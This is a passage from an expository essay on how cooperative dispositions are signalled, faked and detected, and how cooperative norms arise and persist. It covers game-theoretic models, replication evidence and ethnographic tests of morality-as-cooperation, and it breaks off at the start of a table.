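In his last essays, Gauthier answers the Foole differently, by comparing morality to friendship. Hurley explains that, for Gauthier, a true friend treats a friend's needs as reasons to act, and someone who thinks only of his own benefit can't be one. Yet a life with friends is a great benefit, so people can judge friendship worthwhile partly by what it brings them, but they get this benefit only if they don't act for its sake. Gauthier thought morality works the same way, so that only people moved by a promise as such get the full benefit of living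 among those who keep promises. This seems right about the pleasures of friendship, which a false friend can't feel. It is less convincing about the practical benefits, such as loans, introductions and help in a crisis, which a false friend also receives until someone realises he is pretending.

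## How a disposition is shown, faked and detected

Others infer a person's hidden disposition from signals, which are his acts or traits. A mimic is a defector who sends the signals of a cooperator, and how long he can pass for one depends on those signals. Frank's and Gauthier's arguments both depend on how hard the signals are to fake and how well observers read them.

### What keeps a signal honest

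Sincere people and mimics both want others to trust them, so a signal is informative only if sending it is worthwhile for the sincere but not for mimics. Mimics must either lose more by sending it than sincere people do, or gain less. *Cooperating to show that you care* (2021) gives an example of each. Good fighters are less likely to get hurt in a fight, so picking fights can show strength. A hungry chick gains more from food than a full one, so begging can show hunger.

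Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, used a difference in cost to explain public generosity. In their model, each member of a group can pay to provide something for everyone else, such as meat from a hunt. Some members have a hidden quality that makes them better allies and also makes giving cheaper for them. Everyone sees who gave and then picks an ally from among the givers. Being picked once is worth s. If a share f of the group has the quality and only they give, each giver is picked 1/f times on average, so giving brings in s/f. If giving costs c with the quality and c′ without it, the signal is honest when

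c < s/f < c′.

Suppose s = 3, c = 4 and c′ = 12. If 30 per cent of the group has the quality, giving brings in 10, so good hunters gain 6 by giving and poor hunters would lose 2. If only 20 per cent has it, giving brings in 15, so poor hunters start to give too. If 80 per cent has it, giving brings in 3.75, so even good hunters would lose by giving. With these numbers, honest signalling can last only while between 25 and 75 per cent of the group has the quality.

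The condition still holds if c is zero or negative. An honest signal must burden mimics, but it need not burden sincere people. A kind person may enjoy an act that a selfish person would find a burden, which seems to help the case for benevolence. But if the act costs both the same money and earns both the same trust, a selfish person will copy it whenever it is profitable. The act then shows kindness only when it costs more than it brings in, which leaves kind people poorer. For benevolence to benefit the person who has it, mimics must face a higher material cost or get a smaller material gain.

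The hidden quality in this model is also an ability, and a good hunter may still betray an ally. *Cooperating to show that you care* notes that most signalling models concern ability, as when philanthropy shows that a donor is rich. Someone deciding whether to trust a partner also needs to know the partner's intentions.

### Gifts and the intention to stay

*Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment* (Quillien, 2020) models a signal of intention that benefits mimics less. Two partners each decide whether to stay in a joint project or leave. A partner who leaves gets v, whatever the other does, and one who stays alone gets nothing. If both stay, each gets an amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only he knows his own amount in advance.

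Each partner leaves if his own prospects are poor, and knowing this makes the other more inclined to leave too. Suppose everyone stays if the project is worth more than β to them. The chance that a partner stays is then 1 − β, and someone whose project is worth exactly β should be indifferent between staying and leaving:

β(1 − β) = v, which gives β = ½ − ½√(1 − 4v).

The equation has a second solution, but it is unstable. If v is 0.2, people stay when the project is worth more than 0.28 to them, and 52 per cent of pairs stay together. If v is above one quarter, there is no solution, and everyone leaves, even pairs in which both would have gained a lot by staying.

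Quillien then let each partner send a gift first, at a cost of c. Someone who intends to leave will get v whatever his partner does, so he has no reason to send a gift. The convention of staying only if both have sent gifts is therefore stable as long as v is less than 1 − 2√c. If a gift costs 0.04, the limit on v rises from 0.25 to 0.6. When v is 0.4, people send gifts if the project is worth more than 0.48 to them, and 27 per cent of pairs stay together, compared with none without gifts. In a second stable convention, a gift means that the sender will stay whether or not he receives one. Free messages can help a population reach a cooperative equilibrium that already exists, but they can't create one.

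People do seem to use gifts this way. *Pledging one's trustworthiness through gifts* (Danese and Mittone, 2022) reports that ethnographers have recorded many cases of people giving tokens to attract new partners or strengthen existing ties.

Quillien's result depends on a partner who leaves gaining nothing from being trusted, but a cheat does gain from it. When Ann decided whether to invest in Ben, her trust raised an honest Ben's payoff from 2 to 4 and a dishonest Ben's from 2 to 6, so any gift worth sending for the honest Ben was even more worthwhile for the cheat. A gift works better when many deals are possible. If Ann would do ten deals with an honest Ben but drop a cheat after the first, her trust is worth 20 to the honest Ben and 4 to the cheat, so only the honest Ben would gain by sending a gift that cost 10. But a cheat who planned to deal honestly nine times and steal on the tenth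 would also gain by sending it, since her trust is worth 22 to him.

### Green beards and secret handshakes

Biologists use the term "green beard" for an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help anyone else who has it. Carriers would benefit from each other's help, so the gene would spread. But a mutant with the beard and no inclination to help would receive the same help without giving any.

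The economist Arthur Robson described a similar problem in 1990, known as the secret handshake. Suppose everyone defects in the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. A few newcomers then agree on a handshake, cooperate with anyone who uses it and defect against everyone else. They earn 4 when they meet each other and lose nothing to outsiders, so they spread. Eventually a defector learns the handshake and becomes a mimic, who uses it but still defects. If a share x of the population is sincere and a share y are mimics, the sincere earn 4x − y on average, the mimics earn 5x and everyone else earns 0. Mimics always do better than the sincere. Once mimics outnumber the sincere by more than four to one, the sincere do worse than ordinary defectors and die out. Cooperation can return only if someone invents a new handshake.

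A handshake is much safer in a stag hunt, because someone who is going to hunt hare gains nothing by pretending he will hunt stag. He gets a payoff of 3 whether or not others believe him. Signals that take little effort therefore work best where people want to coordinate, and fail where they are tempted to defect.

Frank answered that emotional displays are hard for mimics to fake, because the feelings that produce the display also produce the cooperation. But Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, point out that if faking a display is difficult, selection will favour any mutation that makes it easier. They cite a model in which deceptive signallers and sceptical observers keep evolving in response to each other, resulting in frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation. So even where detection works, some mimics will probably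 survive, as they did in Frank's own model.

### The envelope game

Another way to earn trust is to avoid finding out how much one could gain by betraying it. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) use a game played over many rounds to explain why a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is.

In each round, Ann receives a sealed envelope that contains the amount she would gain by defecting this time. The amount is low (*L*) with probability *z* and high (*H*) otherwise. She can open the envelope or leave it sealed, and then she cooperates or defects. Ben sees whether she looked and what she did, and either ends the relationship or continues it. If he continues, there is another round with probability *w*. Ann earns *a* when she cooperates, which is less than both *L* and *H*. Ben gains when she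 cooperates, but he loses so much when she defects that he would rather not deal with someone who cooperates only when the amount is low.

Suppose Ben leaves if Ann opens an envelope. If she never looks and always cooperates, the relationship is worth a/(1 − w) to her. If she looks, it ends after this round, so she may as well defect whatever she finds. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium if

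a/(1 − w) ≥ zL + (1 − z)H.

If Ben leaves only when she defects, Ann can look for free, and he can rely on her only if the relationship is worth more than the highest temptation:

a/(1 − w) ≥ H.

Not looking makes a difference when the first condition holds and the second doesn't. Suppose a = 1, w = 0.8, L = 2, H = 12 and z = 0.9. The relationship is worth 5 to Ann, which is more than the average temptation of 3 but less than 12. If Ben let her look, she would do best to cooperate until the 12 came up and then take it, for an average total of 7.5. Suppose also that Ben gains 1 when she cooperates and loses 20 when she defects. He would then lose an average of 1.1 a round if he let her look, so he insists that the envelope stay sealed, and they each earn an average total of 5.

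In this game, small favours can deter a rare, large betrayal because Ann doesn't know when the large opportunity has come. Akdeniz and van Veelen worried that small favours can't do this. If the highest temptation were only 4, the relationship alone would keep Ann honest, and Ben wouldn't need to care whether she looked. Hoffman and colleagues suggest this is why people often don't mind a calculating business partner.

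There is also always a bad equilibrium, in which Ann defects and Ben leaves no matter what she does. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations that started with random mixtures of strategies and whose members copied the strategies that earned more. Some populations came to cooperate without looking, while others ended up in the bad equilibrium.

Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, showed that the idea can also work between people who meet once. Ann decides whether to look, Ben decides whether to deal with her, and if he does, she cooperates or defects. Here the low temptation is smaller than her payoff from cooperating. If Ben gains b when she cooperates and loses D when she gives in to the high temptation, she cooperates without looking when

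(H − a)/(H − L) ≤ z < D/(b + D).

With a = 1, L = 0, H = 5, b = 1 and D = 19, the temptation must be low between 80 and 95 per cent of the time. If it is low less than 80 per cent of the time, Ann would defect even without looking, so Ben walks away. Above 95 per cent, a high temptation is so rare that Ben accepts a partner who looks.

Ann doesn't need a conscience to cooperate here. If the temptation is low nine times in ten, defecting with the envelope sealed earns her 0.5 on average, while cooperating earns her 1. Unlike Gauthier's constrained maximiser, she is doing what best serves her at the time, given what she knows. But in the model, she can't open the envelope after Ben has committed himself. If she could, a selfish Ann would look, and Ben should expect this. Her promise not to look would then need backing like any other promise, unless the information was out of her reach or she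 didn't want it.

Hoffman and colleagues think their theory assumes less about people than Frank's does, because it requires only that nobody can weigh up the costs of cooperating while appearing not to. People who weigh up costs often reveal it by asking questions or hesitating, and even their pupils widen. The assumption is plausible when someone must answer on the spot, but much less so when they have time to work out the odds in private.

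In another version of their model, looking tells Ann how likely the relationship is to continue. She can then earn trust by not checking whether anyone will be able to reward or punish her. This comes closer than most reputation arguments to answering Hume's sensible knave, who must keep checking whether a particular crime is safe. If others can tell that he checks, they have grounds to distrust him before he has done anything wrong, but he can still avoid suspicion by checking in private.

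The theory may also explain taboos. People think badly of someone who considers selling a child, even if he decides against it, and worse of him the longer he considers it. Hoffman and colleagues warn that such attitudes can lead to bad policy. People gain trust by refusing to consider tradeoffs, but society as a whole suffers the resulting harm.

### Do uncalculating people deserve more trust?

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016), by Jillian Jordan and colleagues, reports two experiments on whether people help without calculating the cost in order to appear trustworthy. In the first, people could find out exactly what helping would cost them before deciding. In the second, the researchers measured how long people spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could observe how they made the decision. Others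 trusted uncalculating helpers more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

Those results suggest that the extra trust was deserved. They also show that people avoid calculating partly for show, since they held back from it more when someone could see. If enough people learned to hold back only for show, the signal would lose its value.

The evidence is weaker than it first looked. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments, with samples averaging 3.5 times the original size, and 14 replications succeeded. FORRT, which keeps an online atlas of replications, lists the study of uncalculating cooperation among the failures. Holzmeister and colleagues retested only one result from each paper and caution that the outcome may not apply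 to the paper's other results. The theory of the envelope game doesn't depend on this experiment, but it has lost some of its best support from human behaviour.

People who follow moral rules strictly also seem to attract trust. In 2016, Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett compared people who would sacrifice one person to save several with people who refused to. Participants preferred those who refused as partners and trusted them with more money. In 2018, Valerio Capraro and colleagues found that people who refused were no more trustworthy or generous towards strangers than people who were willing to make the sacrifice, although others expected them to be. Signalling theory would predict this, because people give up nothing by refusing in an imaginary dilemma.

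### Why strict rules can protect trust

Keeping a strict rule when it requires a real sacrifice reveals more about a person's disposition. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, modelled a group whose members first decide whether to contribute to a common project. Some face real hardship, such as illness, which makes the burden of contributing outweigh the benefit. Others pretend to face such hardship. Later, strangers decide whether to trust each member based on what he did. People differ only in patience, meaning how much weight they give to a benefit one round later. Patient people take more care of their reputations.

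Suppose patience is spread evenly between 0 and 1, one person in five faces hardship, and a false excuse succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Contributing means giving up 0.5 normally and 2 under hardship. A stranger who trusts someone gives up 1 and gets back 2 if that person repays, so trusting is worthwhile if at least half of those trusted repay. Repaying means giving up 1 but secures the next stranger's trust, which is worth 2, so people repay if their patience is at least 0.5.

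A flexible group would trust people who contributed and people with a plausible excuse. But then everyone with patience below 0.42 would gain by not contributing and hoping others believed their excuse. Only 30 per cent of those with plausible excuses would then repay, so strangers should stop trusting them, and the flexible norm collapses.

A rigid group trusts only those who contributed. People with patience between 0.25 and 0.42 now contribute, because an excuse no longer helps them, and 70 per cent of contributors repay. But genuinely unlucky people lose others' trust. The most patient third of the group also contribute under hardship, giving up 2 each. If a contribution is worth 0.75 to everyone else, as in Lie-Panis and colleagues' illustrations, each of these contributions leaves the group 1.25 worse off overall.

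Strict rules help because observers can check whether someone kept a rule much more easily than whether he had a good reason to break it. Lie-Panis and colleagues therefore expect flexible norms among friends and family, who know each other's circumstances, and rigid ones among strangers. But everyone in their model is selfish, so someone who gives up a lot to keep the rule shows only that he cares about his future. That is enough reason to trust him while his reputation still matters to him, but not in a last interaction or when nobody will find out what he did.

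### Can people spot a defector?

In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can read each other's intentions better than chance. Groups of three students who didn't know each other talked for 30 minutes, knowing that each would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. They could promise to cooperate, but the promises weren't binding. Each student then chose what to do and predicted what the other two would do. Their predictions were better than chance, even though anyone planning to defect had a reason to hide it.

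Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and combined the results with those of the original and two earlier replications. They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which is the odds that people predict cooperation from a real cooperator divided by the odds that they predict it from a defector. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means people do no better than guessing. The table gives the results for Jeannette Brosig's 2002 replication, the three new studies and all six studies together, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

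| Study | Length of talk | Group size | Predictions | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 10 minutes | 2 | 394 | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 25 minutes | 3 or 4 | 168 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 30 minutes | 3 | 167 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 10 to 20 minutes | 2 or 3 | 283 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
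| All six studies | 10 to 30 minutes | 2 to 4 | 1,368 | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

The combined result is clearly better than guessing, but the studies' results vary much more than chance would explain. The study that found no accuracy above chance had the largest groups, which fits Frank's suggestion that people judge better after closer contact. Participants also predicted cooperation too often. Sparks and colleagues left out people who openly said they would defect, because their partners always predicted this correctly and including them would have inflated the accuracy scores.

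Manson and colleagues found that people were much less able to predict who would give when nobody expected a game. They had 105 students talk in groups of three for 10 minutes. The students learned only afterwards that each could keep 3 dollars or give it to another member of the group, who would receive double. They chose to give in about two thirds of decisions. The students could not reliably predict who would give to them, or how the other two would treat each other. Other people watched videos of the conversations. Only those who watched without knowing about the game came close to beating chance, and they were significantly accurate only about people of the opposite sex.

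An earlier experiment by David DeSteno and colleagues linked defection to four gestures: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. Manson and colleagues counted the same gestures and found that they did not predict defection.

One explanation is that people who know about the game talk about it, so their partners are judging whether a promise is a lie. Manson and colleagues regard this as a different task from recognising a defector. Detecting lies may be the more useful skill in business, where people usually know that a deal is coming. But Frank's and Gauthier's arguments require people to detect a lasting disposition to cooperate, and someone may sincerely intend to cooperate today without having one.

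People may also have no fixed disposition to detect. In the same conversations, people gave more often to partners with attractive faces. Those who scored high on a psychopathy questionnaire were less likely to give to someone who had often interrupted them. An observer would have to judge both what Ben is like and how he feels about Ann in particular.

Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied the game show *Golden Balls*, in which contestants often played for very large sums. Contestants cooperated less when more money was at stake, so someone who can be trusted with 3 dollars may not be trustworthy with a much larger sum. Physical contact between contestants, which might look like a sign of warmth, was also associated with less cooperation.

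### Is this accurate enough?

If people correctly judge 70 per cent of cooperators to be cooperators, the combined odds ratio of 2.19 falls short of what Gauthier's argument requires. The odds that a cooperator is judged to be one are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Dividing by 2.19 gives odds of 1.07 for defectors, so 52 per cent of them pass as cooperators. In Gauthier's notation, p is 0.70, q is 0.52 and p/q is about 1.4. With his payoffs, p/q must be above 3 if half the population is constrained, and at least 2 whatever the proportion.

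This is only an illustration, and it assumes that people act on their predictions. It also assumes that two cooperators judge each other independently, so one will often trust the other without being trusted in return. In Gauthier's example, such a pair's average payoff is exactly halfway between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so using 0.70 for p still gives the right result. If half the population is constrained, constrained people earn 0.36 and straightforward ones earn 0.51.

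The conclusion is not very sensitive to measurement error. Across the odds ratio's confidence interval, from 1.34 to 3.57, p/q runs from about 1.1 to 1.8. Being more suspicious helps a little. If people trusted only 30 per cent of cooperators, they would also trust about 16 per cent of defectors, and p/q would be 1.8. But p/q can never exceed the odds ratio, and people this suspicious would lose most of their chances to cooperate. The participants in these studies instead trusted too readily.

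The same skill may be enough where cooperation requires little sacrifice and brings a large benefit. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, a ratio of 1.4 makes constraint worthwhile if about 70 per cent of the population is already constrained. So short conversations could help to sustain honesty once most people are honest, but could not get it started.

People usually know their friends and colleagues for much longer than half an hour. If Ann could judge Ben on 25 separate occasions, each as informative as one of these conversations, and trusted him only if he seemed cooperative on at least 16 of them, she would trust 81 per cent of cooperators and 15 per cent of defectors, a ratio above 5. In practice, the gain would be smaller, because a defector who looks honest will mislead her in the same way each time. The direct evidence on whether knowing someone improves predictions is thin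 and mixed. The few participants in Brosig's study who already knew each other predicted every decision correctly, but participants who knew each other in Sparks and colleagues' first study did no better than chance.

Shared records may encourage cooperation more than conversation does. Nick Feltovich ran a trust game in which an investor could receive a message from the person who would handle the money, see that person's previous decision, or both. Messages had little effect, but seeing the previous decision raised cooperation substantially. A good record is hard to fake because a mimic has to build it by behaving well, giving up what he could have gained by cheating. But it doesn't show what he will do when the gain is unusually large or nobody will find out. Careless cheats also tend to spoil their records first. Defectors who still have clean records are likely to be patient and good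 at hiding their intentions, so they will probably be harder to spot in conversation than the students in these experiments.

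## How cooperative norms arise and persist in societies

Whether honesty benefits a person depends on how others behave. In Gauthier's example, becoming constrained was worthwhile only if more than a third of the population had already done so. A norm is a rule of conduct that people follow partly because others follow it and react when someone breaks it. An honest person can expect to do well where a norm of honesty exists, but that doesn't explain how the norm began or why it lasts.

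### Tipping points

In a stag hunt where each hunter gets 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and nothing for hunting stag alone, stag hunting spreads only if more than 75 per cent of the population already does it. Under the replicator dynamics, a starting share of 80 per cent stag hunters rises to 81 per cent in the next generation and keeps rising, while a starting share of 70 per cent falls to 68.5 per cent and keeps falling.

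A society of hare hunters therefore seems stuck. Skyrms (2001) argues in *The Stag Hunt* that any theory of the social contract must explain how people move from a safe equilibrium to a better but riskier one.

Clustering makes this easier. Suppose people meet their own type with probability r and otherwise meet someone at random. If a share x of the population hunts stag, stag hunters earn 4[r + (1 − r)x] on average, and the tipping point is

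x = (0.75 − r)/(1 − r).

The tipping point falls from 75 to 50 per cent if r is 0.5, and to 17 per cent if r is 0.7. If r is 0.75 or above, a handful of stag hunters can start the change. Skyrms (2007) adds in *Evolution and the social contract* that the clustering can fade once everyone hunts stag, because nobody can then gain by switching to hare. In a prisoner's dilemma, defectors would return as soon as people mixed at random again.

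Interacting only with neighbours doesn't always help cooperation, though. Suppose people stand in a circle and hunt only with the people on either side. A stag hunter at the edge of a cluster has one stag-hunting neighbour and one hare-hunting neighbour, so he earns 2 on average. If he chooses the best reply to his neighbours, he switches to hare, and the cluster shrinks from its edges. Glenn Ellison found in 1993 that when people also make occasional mistakes, such a population spends most of its time hunting hare, and reaches that state faster than one whose members mix at random.

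The result changes if people copy success and can see further than their immediate neighbours. Suppose everyone looks three places in each direction and copies whichever strategy earns more on average. Five stag hunters in a row earn 2, 4, 4, 4 and 2. The hare hunter beside them sees that the nearest three stag hunters average 3.33, more than the 3 that hare hunters earn, so he switches. The stag hunters have no reason to change, so the row grows by one at each end every round, and five people could convert a circle of a thousand. If the hare hunter could see only the stag hunter next to him, who earns 2, he would keep hunting hare.

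*Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* shows that copying others leads to the efficient outcome from many more starting points than does choosing the best reply to what one expects them to do. As the stakes grow arbitrarily large, copying always reaches that outcome, while best replies never do.

Communication can remove the tipping point. If stag hunters recognise each other by a signal and hunt hare with everyone else, they earn 4x + 3(1 − x), or 3 + x, where x is their share of the population. This is more than the 3 that hare hunters earn, however few stag hunters there are. The signal must be one that hare hunters don't already use, which seems hard to meet in a large society. Skyrms reports that Kevin Zollman eased this requirement by combining signals with interaction between neighbours, so that the signal only has to be unused locally.

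People can also create clusters by choosing partners. Skyrms and Robin Pemantle simulated small groups whose members became more likely to return to partners who had brought them high payoffs. Stag hunters soon found one another. If members changed partners quickly and occasionally copied whoever was doing best, everyone ended up hunting stag. If they instead chose the best reply to their last partner, the group split into stag hunters and hare hunters who never dealt with each other.

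### Chance, convention and fairness

Populations can also move between conventions by accident. In the 1990s the economist Peyton Young modelled people who usually choose the best reply to what others have been doing, but sometimes make a mistake or try something new. If mistakes and experiments are rare, the population spends nearly all its time in whichever convention is hardest to leave by accident.

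Suppose 20 people play the stag hunt, and in each round each person has a 10 per cent chance of departing from the current convention. Stag hunting breaks down if at least six people depart from it in the same round, which happens about once in 90 rounds. Hare hunting breaks down only if at least sixteen do, which happens about once in 3 trillion rounds. Random departures therefore favour hare hunting, the safer convention, even though everyone would prefer stag hunting.

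Chance has a better effect in bargaining. Suppose two people divide six coins, and each demands two, three or four. If their demands add up to more than six, both get nothing. Everyone demanding three is a stable convention, but so is a population in which half demand four and half demand two, even though it wastes a third of the coins. Those who demand four get them only when they meet someone who demands two, so both groups average two coins, while a newcomer who demands three averages only 1.5.

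If greedy people making up just over a sixth of the population started asking for three coins instead, three would become the best demand and the unequal arrangement would collapse. More than a third of the population would have to become greedy at once to upset the equal split. Equal division therefore predominates in the very long run, but Skyrms warns that the unequal arrangement could last a long time first. He finds that equal division spreads much faster when people bargain with neighbours and copy the most prosperous.

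Visible differences can make inequality more durable. Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Young simulated bargainers who carried one of two tags that meant nothing at first. In some runs, people with the same tag came to split equally, but when people with different tags met, one group always demanded the larger share and the other accepted the smaller. Nobody in the poorer group could gain by asking for more, because their partner would still demand the larger share and both would get nothing.

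Ken Binmore thinks fairness norms exist to choose among equilibria. Suppose Ann and Ben can earn 10 a week together, or 2 each alone. If they expect to work together for years, many divisions that leave each with more than 2 can last, since either can punish a breach by leaving. A shared idea of fairness lets them choose one without losing money while they argue. In *Natural Justice* (2005), Binmore argues that such a norm survives only if it selects an arrangement that people already have reason to keep. A norm that left Ann with 1 would fail because she would do better alone. On this view, nobody has to act against their own interests to be fair, but fairness norms can't give people much more than their bargaining power would support.

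Anderson (2000), in *Beyond Homo Economicus*, objects that conventions explain only a small range of norms. A driver gains nothing by choosing the wrong side of the road, but people can usually profit by breaking a promise or shirking a duty. If fear of sanctions stops them, someone must have a reason to impose those sanctions. Anderson argues that self-interest alone doesn't give people enough reason to do so, and that people also obey norms because they regard them as binding.

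### Punishment and who pays for it

Withholding help is a clumsy way to punish someone in a group, because it also hurts members who did nothing wrong. In simulations by Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, when agents occasionally made mistakes, reciprocity seldom produced cooperation in groups of more than 10 and almost never in groups of more than 15. Fining individual offenders avoids punishing the rest of the group.

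Suppose ten people can each contribute 1 to a project that returns 5 for every contribution, shared equally among all ten. Each contributor gets back only 0.5 from his own contribution, so he loses 0.5 by contributing, although each would gain 4 if everyone did. Now suppose anyone can pay 0.1 to fine a free rider 0.2. If three of the others are willing to pay, a free rider loses 0.6 in fines to save 0.5. If all nine are willing, he loses 1.8. When everyone contributes, nobody has to pay to fine anyone.

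Starting such a system is harder. A lone punisher among nine free riders pays 0.9 a round, and his fines are too small to change anyone's behaviour. Maintaining it is also a problem, because people can contribute to the project but leave the punishing to others, which economists call second-order free-riding. If each member forgets to contribute 2 per cent of the time, a punisher pays 0.018 a round more than someone who never punishes. This small difference could slowly reduce the number of punishers below three, at which point free-riding becomes profitable again.

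Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1992 that if people punish both rule-breakers and those who fail to punish them, a person loses as much by failing to punish as by breaking the original rule. But they found that this solution works for almost any rule. Suppose ten people must each burn 1 unit of grain a year, and anyone who refuses, or who fails to fine a refuser, is fined a total of 1.8 units by the other nine. Everyone obeys, because obeying loses them less than refusing. The rule helps nobody, and everyone might privately wish it gone, but anyone who stops obeying it alone only makes himself worse off. Punishment can therefore explain why a norm persists, whether or not the norm is useful.

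The remaining difficulty is explaining why anyone punishes before the system is in place. Joseph Henrich and Boyd argued in 2001 that even a weak tendency to copy the majority could offset a disadvantage as small as 0.018. Experiments also show that many people will punish at their own expense. Anderson describes one by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which people playing firms paid to punish shirking workers and reward hard-working ones, even though they would never deal with them again.

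Groups can also make punishment less burdensome. Elinor Ostrom's field studies of communities that successfully manage shared resources found modest penalties that increase with repeated offences. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* finds that more cooperative societies tend to prefer gossip to physical confrontation when people break norms. But small societies can also be harsh. The philosopher Gerald Gaus cites Christopher Boehm's database of hunter-gatherer societies, about half of which practised capital punishment. The true share may be much higher, because central governments treat such executions as murder.

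Gaus argues that even small groups depend on people internalising rules, or coming to obey them for their own sake. He supports this with experiments in which one player can take part of another's money and the victim can retaliate. After retaliation, players who had thought their taking unfair took less the next time, but those who had thought it fair did not. Fines seem to work better on people who already accept the rule. Gaus also notes that models of internalisation often end with a mixture of sincere followers and opportunists, much as Frank's model did.

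### Competition between groups

If punishment can preserve almost any rule, it doesn't explain why so many norms are useful. Boyd and Richerson attribute their usefulness to cultural group selection. Groups whose norms benefit their members grow faster, win wars, attract migrants and are imitated, so their norms spread at the expense of others.

Competition between groups can favour cooperators even when they do worse than defectors in every group. Take two groups of 100 people, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. They play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, and everyone has a baseline of 10. Cooperators end up with 13 and defectors with 14 in the first group, compared with 10 and 11 in the second. If people leave offspring in proportion to these payoffs, the share of cooperators falls to 78.8 per cent in the first group and 18.5 per cent in the second. But the first group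 grows more, so cooperators rise from 50 to 51.7 per cent of the whole population.

This advantage doesn't last if the groups stay separate, because defectors eventually take over each one. Cooperators need the groups to break up and re-form so that some again contain far more cooperators than others. Migration tends to even out these differences, which is why many biologists doubt that group selection has been important in genetic evolution.

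This objection is weaker against the cultural version. A migrant who joins a group that fines free riders has reason to start contributing, so migration need not dilute the norm. Because punishment has already stopped useful behaviour from declining within groups, spread between groups does not have to outpace that decline, and competition between groups only has to select among stable norms.

Critics doubt that this process is powerful enough. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of group extinctions in New Guinea to estimate that a single useful trait would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Imitating successful neighbours could be faster, but people would have to work out which customs had made those neighbours successful. Steven Pinker objected in 2012 that groups don't copy themselves as genes do, and that sacrifices for the group can be explained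 by reputation, kinship and coercion, since a soldier may fight because deserters are shot.

Cultural group selection predicts norms that benefit the group at some individuals' expense, apply only within it, and become more useful where groups compete. If individual advantage is enough to explain norms, people should instead obey mainly when they expect some return, and should favour rules that suit them. An experiment by Peter DeScioli and colleagues supports the last prediction. Players who had done three times as much work as their partners thought it fairer to divide the shared earnings in proportion to work, while their partners thought an equal split was fairer.

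Fehr and Gächter's subjects gave up money with no prospect of return, which seems to favour group selection. But habits people learned in lasting relationships could produce the same behaviour in a laboratory. Such experiments do not settle how the norms spread historically, and both processes may have contributed.

### Seven problems of cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry has tried to explain what norms contain as well as how they survive. His theory, morality-as-cooperation, holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) lists seven of these solutions.

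| Problem | Solution | What people value |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating resources among relatives | Help kin | Family duty |
| Coordinating for mutual benefit | Join in and follow local conventions | Group loyalty |
| Exchange that free riders could exploit | Return favours and avenge injuries | Reciprocity |
| Contests over resources, for the stronger side | Display strength and courage | Bravery |
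| Contests over resources, for the weaker side | Give way | Respect for superiors |
| Disputes over something divisible | Share it | Fairness |
| Disputes over who keeps something | Leave it with whoever had it first | Property rights |

A gene for helping relatives can spread if their relatedness to the helper exceeds c/b, where c is the reproductive success the helper loses and b is the reproductive success the relative gains. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half. Curry and colleagues also count bravery and deference as cooperation, though the connection is less obvious, because rivals who can tell which of them would win don't need to fight, so both avoid injury.

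The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard these seven kinds of behaviour as good, but that societies will rank them differently depending on the problems they face. For example, herders who must defend their animals might value bravery more than traders do.

### Tests on the ethnographic record

To test the first prediction, Curry and colleagues used the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of anthropologists' descriptions of societies. They chose 60 societies from six regions and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and all three discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

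Of the 962 moral judgements collected, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an anthropologist reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described respect for property as good.

This is strong evidence against the claim that some societies regard, say, loyalty to kin as a vice, but it is weaker than a success rate of 99.9 per cent suggests. A phrase such as "family loyalty" or "property rights", which already implies approval, was enough for a positive code. The coding also depended on the readers' judgement. Agreement between the first two readers and the third was 0.58 overall, 0.75 for property and only 0.14 for fairness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The third reader had counted general sharing as fairness, while the others counted only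 sharing that settled a dispute. Curry and colleagues reply that the readers disagreed about whether a paragraph was relevant, but never about whether a moral judgement was positive or negative.

They found an average of 4.4 of the seven values in each society, and more in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, so some of the gaps probably reflect what anthropologists chose to write down. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a paper on religion and cooperation, warns that missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes can bias studies of this kind.

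Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by having a computer count words. They listed words for each value, such as "clan" for family and "mediator" for fairness, and searched for them in 9,653 paragraphs containing 1.6 million words. To check the method, they compared its results with the earlier hand coding. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

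| Value | 60 societies, by hand | The same 60, by machine | All 256, by machine |
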